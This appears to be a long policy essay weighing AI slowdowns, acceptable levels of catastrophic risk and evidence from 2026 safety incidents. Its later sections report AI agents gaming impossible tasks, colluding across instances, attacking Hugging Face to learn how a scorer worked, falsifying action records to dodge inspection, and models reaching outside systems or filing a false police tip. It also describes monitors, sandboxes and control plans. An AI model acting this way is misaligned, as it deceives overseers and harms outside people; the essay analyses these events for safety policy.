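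These people all expect more cooperation to mean less risk, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them start from the same premise, that the danger comes mainly from building powerful AI before anyone knows how to align it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't share that premise and think percentages for AI catastrophe have no sound basis. The numbers are most useful for showing what follows from Greenblatt's view, which could also be wrong, that safety depends largely on how much time developers have.

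### What developers could do with more time

Amodei thinks a year of delay is worth far more now than it would have been in 2023, because today's models are capable enough to learn from. He calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

One of Greenblatt's examples shows the kind of work that takes time. As he recalls it, Google DeepMind noticed that its models kept lamenting that they were failures, and its researchers looked for the cause. The base model, trained only on a large body of data, didn't do this, and applying reinforcement learning to it didn't cause the behavior. The behavior appeared when they trained the model on examples of the kind of answers they wanted. They removed every example that looked anything like depression and retrained the model, but the behavior remained. Greenblatt concludes that one generation of models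 can pass deep traits to the next through training data, even when the data shows no obvious sign of them.

A company in a hurry would probably have stopped after removing the bad examples. Stopping there could produce the kind of fix Greenblatt fears, one that makes incidents rarer without solving the underlying problem. He finds it plausible that mundane work would be enough to prevent a takeover, with companies fixing problems as they appeared, checking that the fixes had worked, and publishing enough for outsiders to check too. But this would be slow and fairly expensive, and he can easily imagine a situation that is "totally manageable but brutally mismanaged in practice". If he's right, more time would help even without a great discovery.

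Kokotajlo thinks a few months are nowhere near enough. He gives 80,000 Hours several reasons:

- Some failures may stay hidden until it's too late to correct them, so developers can't just test, fix and repeat.
- Delays add up. There may be several changes in how developers build AI before superintelligence arrives, and after any of them they might have to stop, reassess and start some training again.
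- Developers may have to pay part of the safety tax in time, for example through longer training.
- Most things take more than three months, and making a mind that is smarter than people and shares their values is an unusually deep problem.

He isn't sure that even a decade would be enough, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. He hopes people could get AI systems to the level of human researchers, make sure they were honest, and run a billion of them at 100 times human speed, in which case a few years might be enough.

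Under Plan C, the company would need to know that it could believe its AI researchers before it could count on their speed to make up for the short time available. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person gets through 25 years of thinking in three months. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of *AI 2040*, explains how Plan A deals with the problem of trust. At first, people wouldn't trust the AIs at all. They would keep the AIs in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and have AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they did. Researchers would also build some misaligned AIs on purpose, under very strict conditions, to see what they tried. People would rely on the AIs for billions of years' worth of alignment research only once the AIs were doing it honestly.

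Most of those first steps depend on people reading results, arguing about them and deciding what to believe, and faster AI can't speed that up much. The case for years rather than months is therefore strongest before the handover. After it, developers could get a lot of thinking done in a short time, but a mistake about whether to trust the AIs would also have consequences quickly.

Some people think the period before the handover would itself be dangerous. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reader argues that nobody could keep control of millions of AIs as capable as top human experts for years, however good the regulation. "A million digital von Neumanns is an apocalyptic event", he writes, meaning the mathematician John von Neumann. The person replying for *AI 2040* asks who would build the superintelligence, since inspectors would be watching all legal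 AI research. That is a fair answer to the danger of a secret human project, but it is less convincing if the danger is the AIs themselves, because it assumes that the monitoring works on systems as clever as the people who designed it.

### How fast AI could use the time up

The value of a month of delay depends on how much AI would otherwise have improved in that month. METR estimates that Anthropic's models recently improved twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI, so a month of delay probably already matters more than it used to. But expert reviewers have flatly rejected research papers by leading AI agents, so AI can't yet do all of the research itself.

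Greenblatt expects AI to be able to do this by about 2030 or 2031. He told Dwarkesh Podcast that AI research suits present training methods unusually well. A company can set a model thousands of small tasks, such as training a tiny AI model to a given standard as fast as possible, and score the results automatically. Partial progress is also measurable, which is often not the case in mathematics, and improvements tend to add up rather than interfere with one another. He expects skill at small tasks to carry over to the real work fairly well, but not amazingly. He thinks AI can already match mediocre researchers, but that such researchers don't help much.

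Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, doubted that the most important ideas come from tasks like these. His example was the discovery of scaling laws, which describe how a model improves with more data and computing power. Researchers had no quick score showing that these were worth looking for. Patel also pointed out that many clever people were trying to get AI to reason in 2022, and it didn't work until companies had far more computing power. Greenblatt replied that ideas in AI research are shallow compared with those in mathematics, and that anyone can explain scaling laws quickly. He thinks AI systems mainly lack good judgement about the details of experiments, and that their judgement is improving. He agreed that computing power helps a lot, partly because it makes up for bugs and badly chosen settings, but thinks a huge amount of skilled labour would help as well.

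Greenblatt's median estimate is that once AI can do all of the research, four or five years of progress will happen in one year. Patel ended the debate more inclined to expect a significant acceleration, but unsure that it would be that large. Kokotajlo expects full automation sooner, with a median estimate of the end of 2028. They're extrapolating from tasks that AI does well to a job that it can't yet do, so it isn't surprising that they differ by two or three years.

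If Greenblatt is right about the speed, three months would bring as much progress as 12 to 15 months did at the old pace, and a developer six months behind would be two years or more behind in capability. A pause at that point would hold back much more progress than a pause of the same length today. It would also be harder to agree on, because the leader would have more to gain by refusing and everyone else would have more to fear. Kokotajlo argues that preventing such an acceleration is worthwhile even for people who don't worry about misalignment, because without the acceleration a six-month lead isn't enough to take over the world.

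### How a slowdown could waste time

Time is useful only if developers spend it on safety work and the slowdown lasts long enough for them to finish that work. Amodei himself warns against wasting the time. A company could use a delay to prepare its next product, or a government could spend ten years arguing about what counts as safe.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives several reasons not to develop AI too slowly even when everyone means well, mainly that agreements fall apart. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so it would gradually get easier to build dangerous AI in secret. And while people wait for safer AI, they go without its help against other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. He thinks these are reasons to finish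 within a couple of decades, not to hurry.

The reply on behalf of the *AI 2040* team puts the chance that their agreement would dissolve or badly weaken before 2040 at around 50%, and the chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected by then at about 10%. By these estimates, the world would have about an even chance of getting the full decade of safety work the plan relies on.

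One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that limits on large data centres won't buy much time if researchers remain free to share ideas, because somebody may find a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. He would make it a crime to spread advanced AI knowledge. The project's plan instead requires companies to publish their research so that others can check it. The project replied that its plan also aims to slow the search for better algorithms, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Neither side has good evidence on how likely such a discovery is. If it is likely, publishing research could shorten the delay that the plan depends on.

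Another reader thought several decades would be valuable because people could use the time to make humans more intelligent, and the smarter humans could work out what to do next. Kokotajlo doubted that such enhancement could reach most of the population in under 30 years. He also worried that a smarter generation might race to superintelligence faster.

### Catching up when the limits end

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that even a slowdown that developers use well could leave the world worse off if it ends suddenly. Under the *AI 2040* plan, countries would hold back better algorithms but keep building chips. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much AI computing power as when the pause began, and by 2040 about 100 times as much again.

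By the plan's estimate, each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway recursive self-improvement, about five times as fast. If the agreement broke down in 2033, after a 100-fold increase (two tenfold increases), the explosion would be 25 times as fast (5 × 5). In 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast. What might have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheater could also use every algorithm that the agreement had banned as too dangerous. Knowing this, each country would be tempted to break the agreement before another did.

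Davidson accepts that this matters less to someone who already expects disaster. If an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't add much risk. But if the risk were only 10%, and the world would otherwise have avoided an explosion because it lacked the computing power for one, a failed agreement could do serious harm.

Davidson's objection also casts doubt on the optimistic estimates for Plan A. Suppose the risk is 7% if the agreement lasts, and that it has an even chance of lasting. For the total risk to be Kokotajlo's 15%, the risk after a breakdown would have to be about 23%. That is well below the 35% or so that Greenblatt expects overall, so even a broken agreement would have to leave the world safer than it is now. Davidson thinks a broken agreement could easily leave it more dangerous.

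The main safeguard in *AI 2040* is that if somebody broke the agreement, countries could destroy the chips built since it began. Davidson doubts they would do so, given the enormous economic cost. He leans toward starting with the opposite approach, which is to ban new chip factories and data centres while slowly improving algorithms. If that went badly, governments could still allow more chips later, whereas it would be very hard to persuade anyone to give up chips they already had.

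Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this is a very reasonable alternative. He still prefers to let computing power grow, because countries can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than larger versions of current ones. More computing power would also make safety easier to achieve. If the safest design needed ten times as much computation as its rivals, a world still building data centres could supply the extra computation within a year or two.

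*Plan A by AI 2040*, a generally favourable review, answers Davidson differently. It argues that the risk depends less on how fast an explosion goes than on how much people know about alignment when it begins, and that they would know more after several years of research. This would be a good answer if researchers had finished a method they could apply once and then trust. But if they still needed to check each new generation of AI, a two-week explosion would leave them no time, however much they had learned.

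Short delays cause much less of this problem. The world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, according to data from the research group Epoch AI that 80,000 Hours cites. A three-month wait would therefore increase capacity by roughly a third, which would make an intelligence explosion about a quarter faster by the rule in *AI 2040*. If the hypothetical company used the wait to find out why its model edited the log, that would probably be worth a slightly faster explosion later. It is less certain that a ten-year pause ending in a race would be worth the faster explosion that followed.

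## How large a risk is acceptable

In a 2023 talk, Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, described how a company might align very powerful AI if it had to do so soon. The plan relied on measures much like Karnofsky's, such as having AI systems check each other's work. When Shlegeris published the transcript, he added that his attitude in the talk now seemed "way too blasé". He put the chance of an AI takeover at something like 10–20% if companies built such AI within ten years and followed a plan like his.

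He had stopped noticing how bad that risk was, partly because his own estimate used to be much higher and partly because he so often argued with people whose estimates still were. He still wanted companies to follow a plan at least that good, since he expected them to do something riskier. But he thought it totally unacceptable for companies to impose such a risk on the world by themselves, and he thought it plausible that people should aim for enough coordination to reduce it to 1%.

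An 85% chance of avoiding takeover is better than many people in this debate expect. Whether a 15% chance of takeover is acceptable depends on what people would gain by taking that risk and whether they could get the same benefits more safely.

### What other industries accept

In 1997, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed two benchmarks for judging changes to existing power stations. A reactor should suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactive material no more than once in 100,000 years. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that Britain's nuclear regulator considers the risk from a plant unacceptable if a member of the public has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from it each year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below one in a million.

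American guidance for airliners has long set a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for any failure that would prevent a safe landing. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how regulators arrived at such a small number. Faults in aircraft systems caused about four accidents in every 10 million flying hours, and regulators aimed for fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible faults that could each cause a fatal accident, so they allowed each fault a hundredth of that target, or one in a billion per hour. The current rule, *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), states that nobody should expect such a failure in the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type.

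Estimates of the risk from AI are far higher. A reactor that only just met the core damage benchmark would take more than 1,000 years to reach a 10% cumulative chance of core damage, which doesn't necessarily hurt anyone outside the plant. Even Greenblatt's 7% estimate for a decade of strong international cooperation averages about 0.7% a year. If takeover killed everyone, which it might not, that annual risk would be 70 times the level British regulators call unacceptable.

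These limits don't transfer directly to AI. Regulators got the aviation figure from accident statistics, and nobody has statistics on AI takeovers. One reason to be stricter with AI is that nobody could learn from human extinction, whereas investigators can find the cause of a plane crash and ground similar aircraft. But AI's benefits might also be much larger, which is a reason to be less strict. A coal plant could make the same electricity as a nuclear power station, but superintelligence might cure diseases that nothing else would cure for a long time.

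The way regulators use their numbers may be more helpful than the numbers themselves. The NRC uses its safety goals to guide rules in general, but not to decide specific licences. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), combines probabilities with a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. For some evacuation equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of a probability, because too many different things can lead to an evacuation. A regulator could likewise forbid the hypothetical company from letting a model that is being tested access the testers' log, without first settling how likely an AI takeover is.

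### Setting a limit for AI

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. But the agreement let them define the thresholds by what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues found that companies didn't appear to have clear limits on how likely or severe a harm they would accept. They recommend that a company decide how much risk is acceptable and use that to help set capability thresholds like Anthropic's. The company would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because tests of capabilities are much more reliable than estimates of risk.

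A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to discover a risk and then decide it is acceptable. It also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and giving each only part of the problem. For example, one might estimate how much a model helps someone obtain a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it.

Regulators would also have to decide whose risk to count. Suppose five companies each train four models a year, and each model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. Each company could call its own risk small, but together the risk would be about 2% a year. It would be worse still to let companies count only the risk they add to the risk from their competitors. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

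### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people who would refuse even a 10% risk forget how dangerous life already is. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, they would face the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for the rest of their lives and live about 1,400 more years on average. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's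 lives, the limit would be 33%.

Hardly anyone proposes never building superintelligence, so it is more useful to ask when a delay is worth its cost. About 60 million people die each year out of some 8.2 billion, or 0.7%. Suppose superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths. Then waiting a year is better for people now alive if it reduces the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.7 percentage points. (The break-even point is slightly lower when the risk is high, because some of those who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway. With a starting risk of 10%, it is 0.63 points.)

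By this standard, the first year or two of delay looks well worthwhile. If we use Greenblatt's estimates and fill the gaps between them as before, going from about six months of lead time to two years would remove about 10 points of risk, or nearly 7 for each extra year. Going from two years to ten would remove another 6 points, or about 0.75 a year, which is close to the point where the benefits and harms of delay balance. So someone who accepts his figures and cares only about people now alive could strongly favour a two-year slowdown and be undecided about a ten-year one.

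The hypothetical company's 91-day wait would be justified if it reduced the risk by 0.18 percentage points, or about 1 in 550. A smaller reduction would probably be enough, because by Lifland's reasoning research continues during a wait, so superintelligence would be delayed by less than 91 days and fewer lives would be lost.

This reasoning assumes that superintelligence would prevent all deaths, including those from accidents and murder, and that a takeover would kill everyone. It ignores any other improvement in people's lives. It also assumes that a delay would go as planned, but Bostrom lists many ways it might not. A pause that came too early could make people unwilling to pause later, when it would help more. A pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. If cures came some time after superintelligence, a year's delay would still push them back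 by a year, so that gap matters less than it might seem.

### Why slow safety progress can favour haste

In the real world, the value of waiting changes as the risk falls. Bostrom models this by having safety work remove a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The waiting times below come from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from the formula.

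| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait if the risk starts at 5% | If it starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | Risk at which to launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | None | None | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The acceptable risk in this model depends heavily on how fast safety research is progressing. If researchers are making no progress, Bostrom sees little point in letting people die while they try, so he would launch at risks far higher than a nuclear regulator would accept. If they are making rapid progress, he would wait until the risk had fallen to about 1%. People who think alignment is very hard therefore can't assume that this kind of calculation supports a long halt unless they also believe the extra time would help.

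One of Bostrom's assumptions overstates the case for haste. To give people an average of 40 years of remaining life, he assumes that 2.5% of them die every year, starting immediately, which is more than three times the actual rate. The rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but 0.7% is a better figure for delays of a few years. Using 0.7% in his formula lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to about 6% if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, and from 3.4% to about 1% if it removes half.

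Bostrom expects safety to progress fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because researchers could then study that system and use its help. His rough advice is to move quickly until then and pause briefly before full deployment, typically for months or a few years. This resembles the plan in which a company saves most of its lead until its models can do safety research. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, interprets Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Planning a brief pause would be little comfort if nobody could get the leading companies to stop at the right moment.

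### Extra income and extra years

Bostrom's argument depends almost entirely on AI making people live longer. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, shows in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much less risk people should accept if AI only makes them richer.

Jones supposes that AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year, with a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. He made up the risk for illustration. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, it is best to use the AI for 40 years. People would end up 55 times as rich, but there would be a 1-in-3 chance of extinction along the way. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should shut the AI down at once. Many economists think it is more realistic to assume that extra income loses its value faster as people get richer. In that case, even at a 1% yearly risk, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total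 risk of 4%.

In a second version, the whole risk comes when people start using the AI. If extra money loses its value at the faster rate, 10% growth justifies a risk of about 5%, and even infinite income justifies only about 7%. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on AI making people live much longer. Someone who expects faster growth but no great medical advances should accept a few percent at most.

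Jones also thinks society should spend heavily to reduce the risk. His 2025 paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers value a life at. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. In most of the cases he considers, it makes sense to spend at least 1% of GDP a year on making AI safer, even without counting future generations.

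### Future generations and doubtful benefits

The 0.7-point break-even is lower for people who doubt the benefits. If superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by only 0.35 points to be worthwhile, and if it would prevent a tenth of them, by 0.07. Delay would also do less harm if ordinary medicine, perhaps with help from today's AI, would soon find the same cures. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments could push the best launch date back considerably, but one reader of his paper complained that he never examines how likely such treatments are.

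Counting future generations moves the figure much further. Suppose 99 people will live in the future for every person alive now if humanity survives. Extinction would then mean the loss of 100 times as many lives, while a year's delay would still lead to the deaths of only 0.7% of the present population. A delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by just 0.007 percentage points, or about 1 in 14,000. Counting more future people can't lower this threshold to zero, because another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, might wipe out humanity during the wait. If that danger were 0.1% a year (an invented figure) and superintelligence would remove it, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points.

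Counting future generations doesn't always strengthen the case for caution. Jones imagines a world in which the same number of people are born each year and AI would double their lifespans. Twice as many people would then be alive at any time, so a planner who counted everyone equally would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. But this assumes that people must use the AI now or never. If they could have the same AI later at lower risk, future generations would still live longer and would lose almost nothing from the delay. Jones accepts that a delay may be best while the risk is still falling. Houlden's extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) finds, after a correction to its code, that a pause would be worthwhile in some cases.

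In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He also found that selfish people who want to survive should accept more risk than would be rational for humanity. Better safety techniques might therefore not always help, because they could persuade such people to launch a system they otherwise wouldn't.

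Bostrom deliberately considers only people already alive. He apparently wrote in the online discussion of his paper that this isn't the viewpoint he would endorse all things considered. His 97% therefore applies only to a narrow question, and he doesn't offer it as a policy. Jones's models have a related gap. They treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same danger either way. Jones acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse.

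### Who may accept the risk for others

Shlegeris objected to the 10–20% because people could not refuse the risk the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. Superintelligence would affect everyone, and so far the managers of a few companies are deciding when it happens. Koessler and colleagues mention the consent of the people affected as one test that regulators can use for other risks.

Unanimous consent is impossible, though, because people have different interests. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. A healthy 30-year-old who supports a 20-year halt gives up little, while an 80-year-old would probably not live to see the end of it. Those who would die during a delay haven't consented to it either, so the lack of consent is an objection to waiting as well as to going ahead.

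Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limit, although they encourage companies to experiment with their own limits in the meantime. A regulator answers to a government that voters may be able to remove, and doesn't profit from the launch. But it answers to only one country. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's population, so even if both governments agreed on a level of risk, most of the people exposed to it would have had no say.

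Polls have generally found that most Americans would like AI development to go more slowly. This is some evidence against the present pace, but it doesn't show whether people would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for a cure for cancer. Regulators in other industries sometimes look instead at everyday risks such as driving, but these are a poor guide here because drivers choose the risk and can stop.

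The Covid-19 pandemic may be a closer comparison, because governments made many of the decisions for everyone. In an early version of his 2025 paper, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a roughly 0.3% risk of death. At the same rate, avoiding a 1% risk from AI would be worth about 13% of a year's GDP. But many Americans thought the Covid restrictions cost too much, even though the disease was already killing people. They might be less willing to pay to prevent an AI takeover that may never come.

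## How well careful practice works today

Whatever level of risk people decide to accept, they need to know whether current safety work keeps the risk from AI below that level. Before 2026, most of the evidence came from tests that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour. In 2026, AI agents also attacked or misused real computer systems, including at organisations that were trying hard to be careful. There was some evidence that newer models were improving.

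### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident began on July 8, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of tasks that measure hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back some data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents completely from one another. Some of the tasks were mistakenly impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to break in.

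Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could exchange messages. Within five days, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had believed that only one or two agents attacked the company.

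In a shorter summary, Greenblatt adds that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task. But they believed that the scoring software would read the record of each agent's work and reject any flag obtained dishonestly, so they spent days trying to make cheating look like honest work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

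When these agents expected an inspection, they mostly tried to hide what they were doing. Some worked out how to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsified passages. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others.

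In July, Anthropic described milder cases, including agents that altered records and hid a code change. Real agents have now tampered with records to get past an assessor, which makes the alarming explanation more plausible for the hypothetical company with six edited logs.

The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that ordinary care can fail badly, even at a company with plenty of money and security expertise. It is weaker evidence about AI takeover, because the agents were trying to pass a test, misunderstood how it worked, and left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. That may reassure OpenAI's customers, but not people who expect the first dangerous AI to cause trouble inside the company that built it.

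The independent investigation also had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and needed the last visit partly because their earlier data was incomplete. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They admit that in some judgement calls they considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their conclusions. They didn't examine OpenAI's plans for preventing another incident.

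OpenAI responded to the incident by saying on August 18 that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The incident also helped persuade Amodei that the whole industry should slow down. Supporters of ordinary care can fairly say that OpenAI was learning from its mistake, but it did so only after its agents had attacked another company for days. There may not be time to learn that way with a much more capable system.

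### Mistakes by careful testers

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems without permission. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, seven months after the incident happened, among transcripts that the first search had missed. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This makes it less likely that many incidents remain undiscovered. But fewer than 2% of those 481 million transcripts showed any sign of internet access, so four incidents in 481 million is a poor estimate of how often Claude would misuse an open connection.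 Claude also did the detailed review, which is a problem if related models overlook the same things.

Anthropic's audits before release hadn't revealed such severe misalignment. The company also couldn't find a single cause for the biased reasoning that one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, showed during its incident. It did find that this reasoning had become less common in successive models, and it thinks changes to their training are responsible. The investigation therefore gives some support to both sides of the debate over whether ordinary care is enough.

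The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had trouble with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%) of a hacking test, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose and switched off the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models.

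After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By October 1, about eight weeks after it published its report on the incident, it could resume most of its work (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A pause that long would use up well over half of a developer's three-month lead.

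These incidents can be explained by the actions of the testers, who left open a connection they should have closed or watched, or by those of the models, which used it in ways they shouldn't have. Anthropic at first told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and weren't evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

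Better engineering will solve the problem if the configuration was its only cause. But human testers will always make some mistakes, so a model is safe only if it behaves acceptably when they do. The 21% in AISI's test is also hard to attribute to a mistaken setting, because AISI deliberately connected the model to the internet.

In October, Anthropic disclosed several less serious cases. Its models had exploited a software flaw on an outside server, got around restrictions on data and on their own tools, and submitted a sensitive form, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and described the real-world impact of the cases it had found as minimal.

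Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, was trying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a false tip through a police form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the message as spam, and nobody investigated it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden it to submit forms.

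The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting a spam message. That delay should worry Anthropic more than the message itself, which it would be silly to treat as a step toward AI takeover. The company has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

These organisations aren't unusually careless. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst ones, including what the agents were trying to achieve. Companies that disclose the most will look the worst for a while, so a long list of incidents at Anthropic doesn't show that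 its models are more dangerous than those of a company that publishes little.

### Better results from newer models

The best evidence that care works is that developers have made some kinds of misbehaviour rarer. Biased reasoning has declined in Anthropic's models, and the company also reports substantial progress on older tests in which models had resorted to blackmail. That fits Leike's experience that fairly simple changes to training can remove alarming behaviour. But the altered records and hidden code change that Anthropic described in July were different problems, so success with one kind of misbehaviour doesn't prevent others.

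Anthropic has also added safeguards outside the model. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it takes effect, then ends the task and alerts a person. The company reviewed the sandboxes (enclosed environments meant to limit what an AI system can reach) that it had used in recent tests. It found that models had exploited some configuration mistakes, but it found no case in which this compromised an outside system.

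### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its risk reports, Anthropic tries to turn evidence like this into an overall judgement. The second report, a 186-page document from August, covers February to July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic also disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in the classifiers meant to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons.

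The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has several layers:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal from testers.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would cause little harm.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behaviour. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of the finished models.
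- Severe misalignment might instead appear only in certain situations, but the expected harm from that is low too.
- If a model did try to do something catastrophic, monitoring and security would probably stop it. For a model with severe hidden misalignment in everything it does, Anthropic says only that this is "somewhat likely".

The layers support each other, so the argument can hold even if one of them is weak. But Anthropic itself doesn't expect the last layer to be very dependable against a thoroughly misaligned model, so it has to rely on having avoided such a model or on the model being too weak to succeed.

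In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models in July was low. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

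The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. That is a serious criticism, because a company needs its risk assessment most when the risk has risen, and a finding of low risk is reassuring only if someone has checked that the methods can detect a higher one. The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

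The review had its own weaknesses. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and lacked the access that embedded evaluators now have. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages. It did neither, which counts in its favour because the assessment was unflattering.

METR isn't fully independent, either. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that it has close social ties to AI companies, some of whose employees work in the same research centre. If those ties influenced the review, they probably made it more lenient, so they give more reason to doubt METR's agreement that the risk was low than to doubt its criticism.

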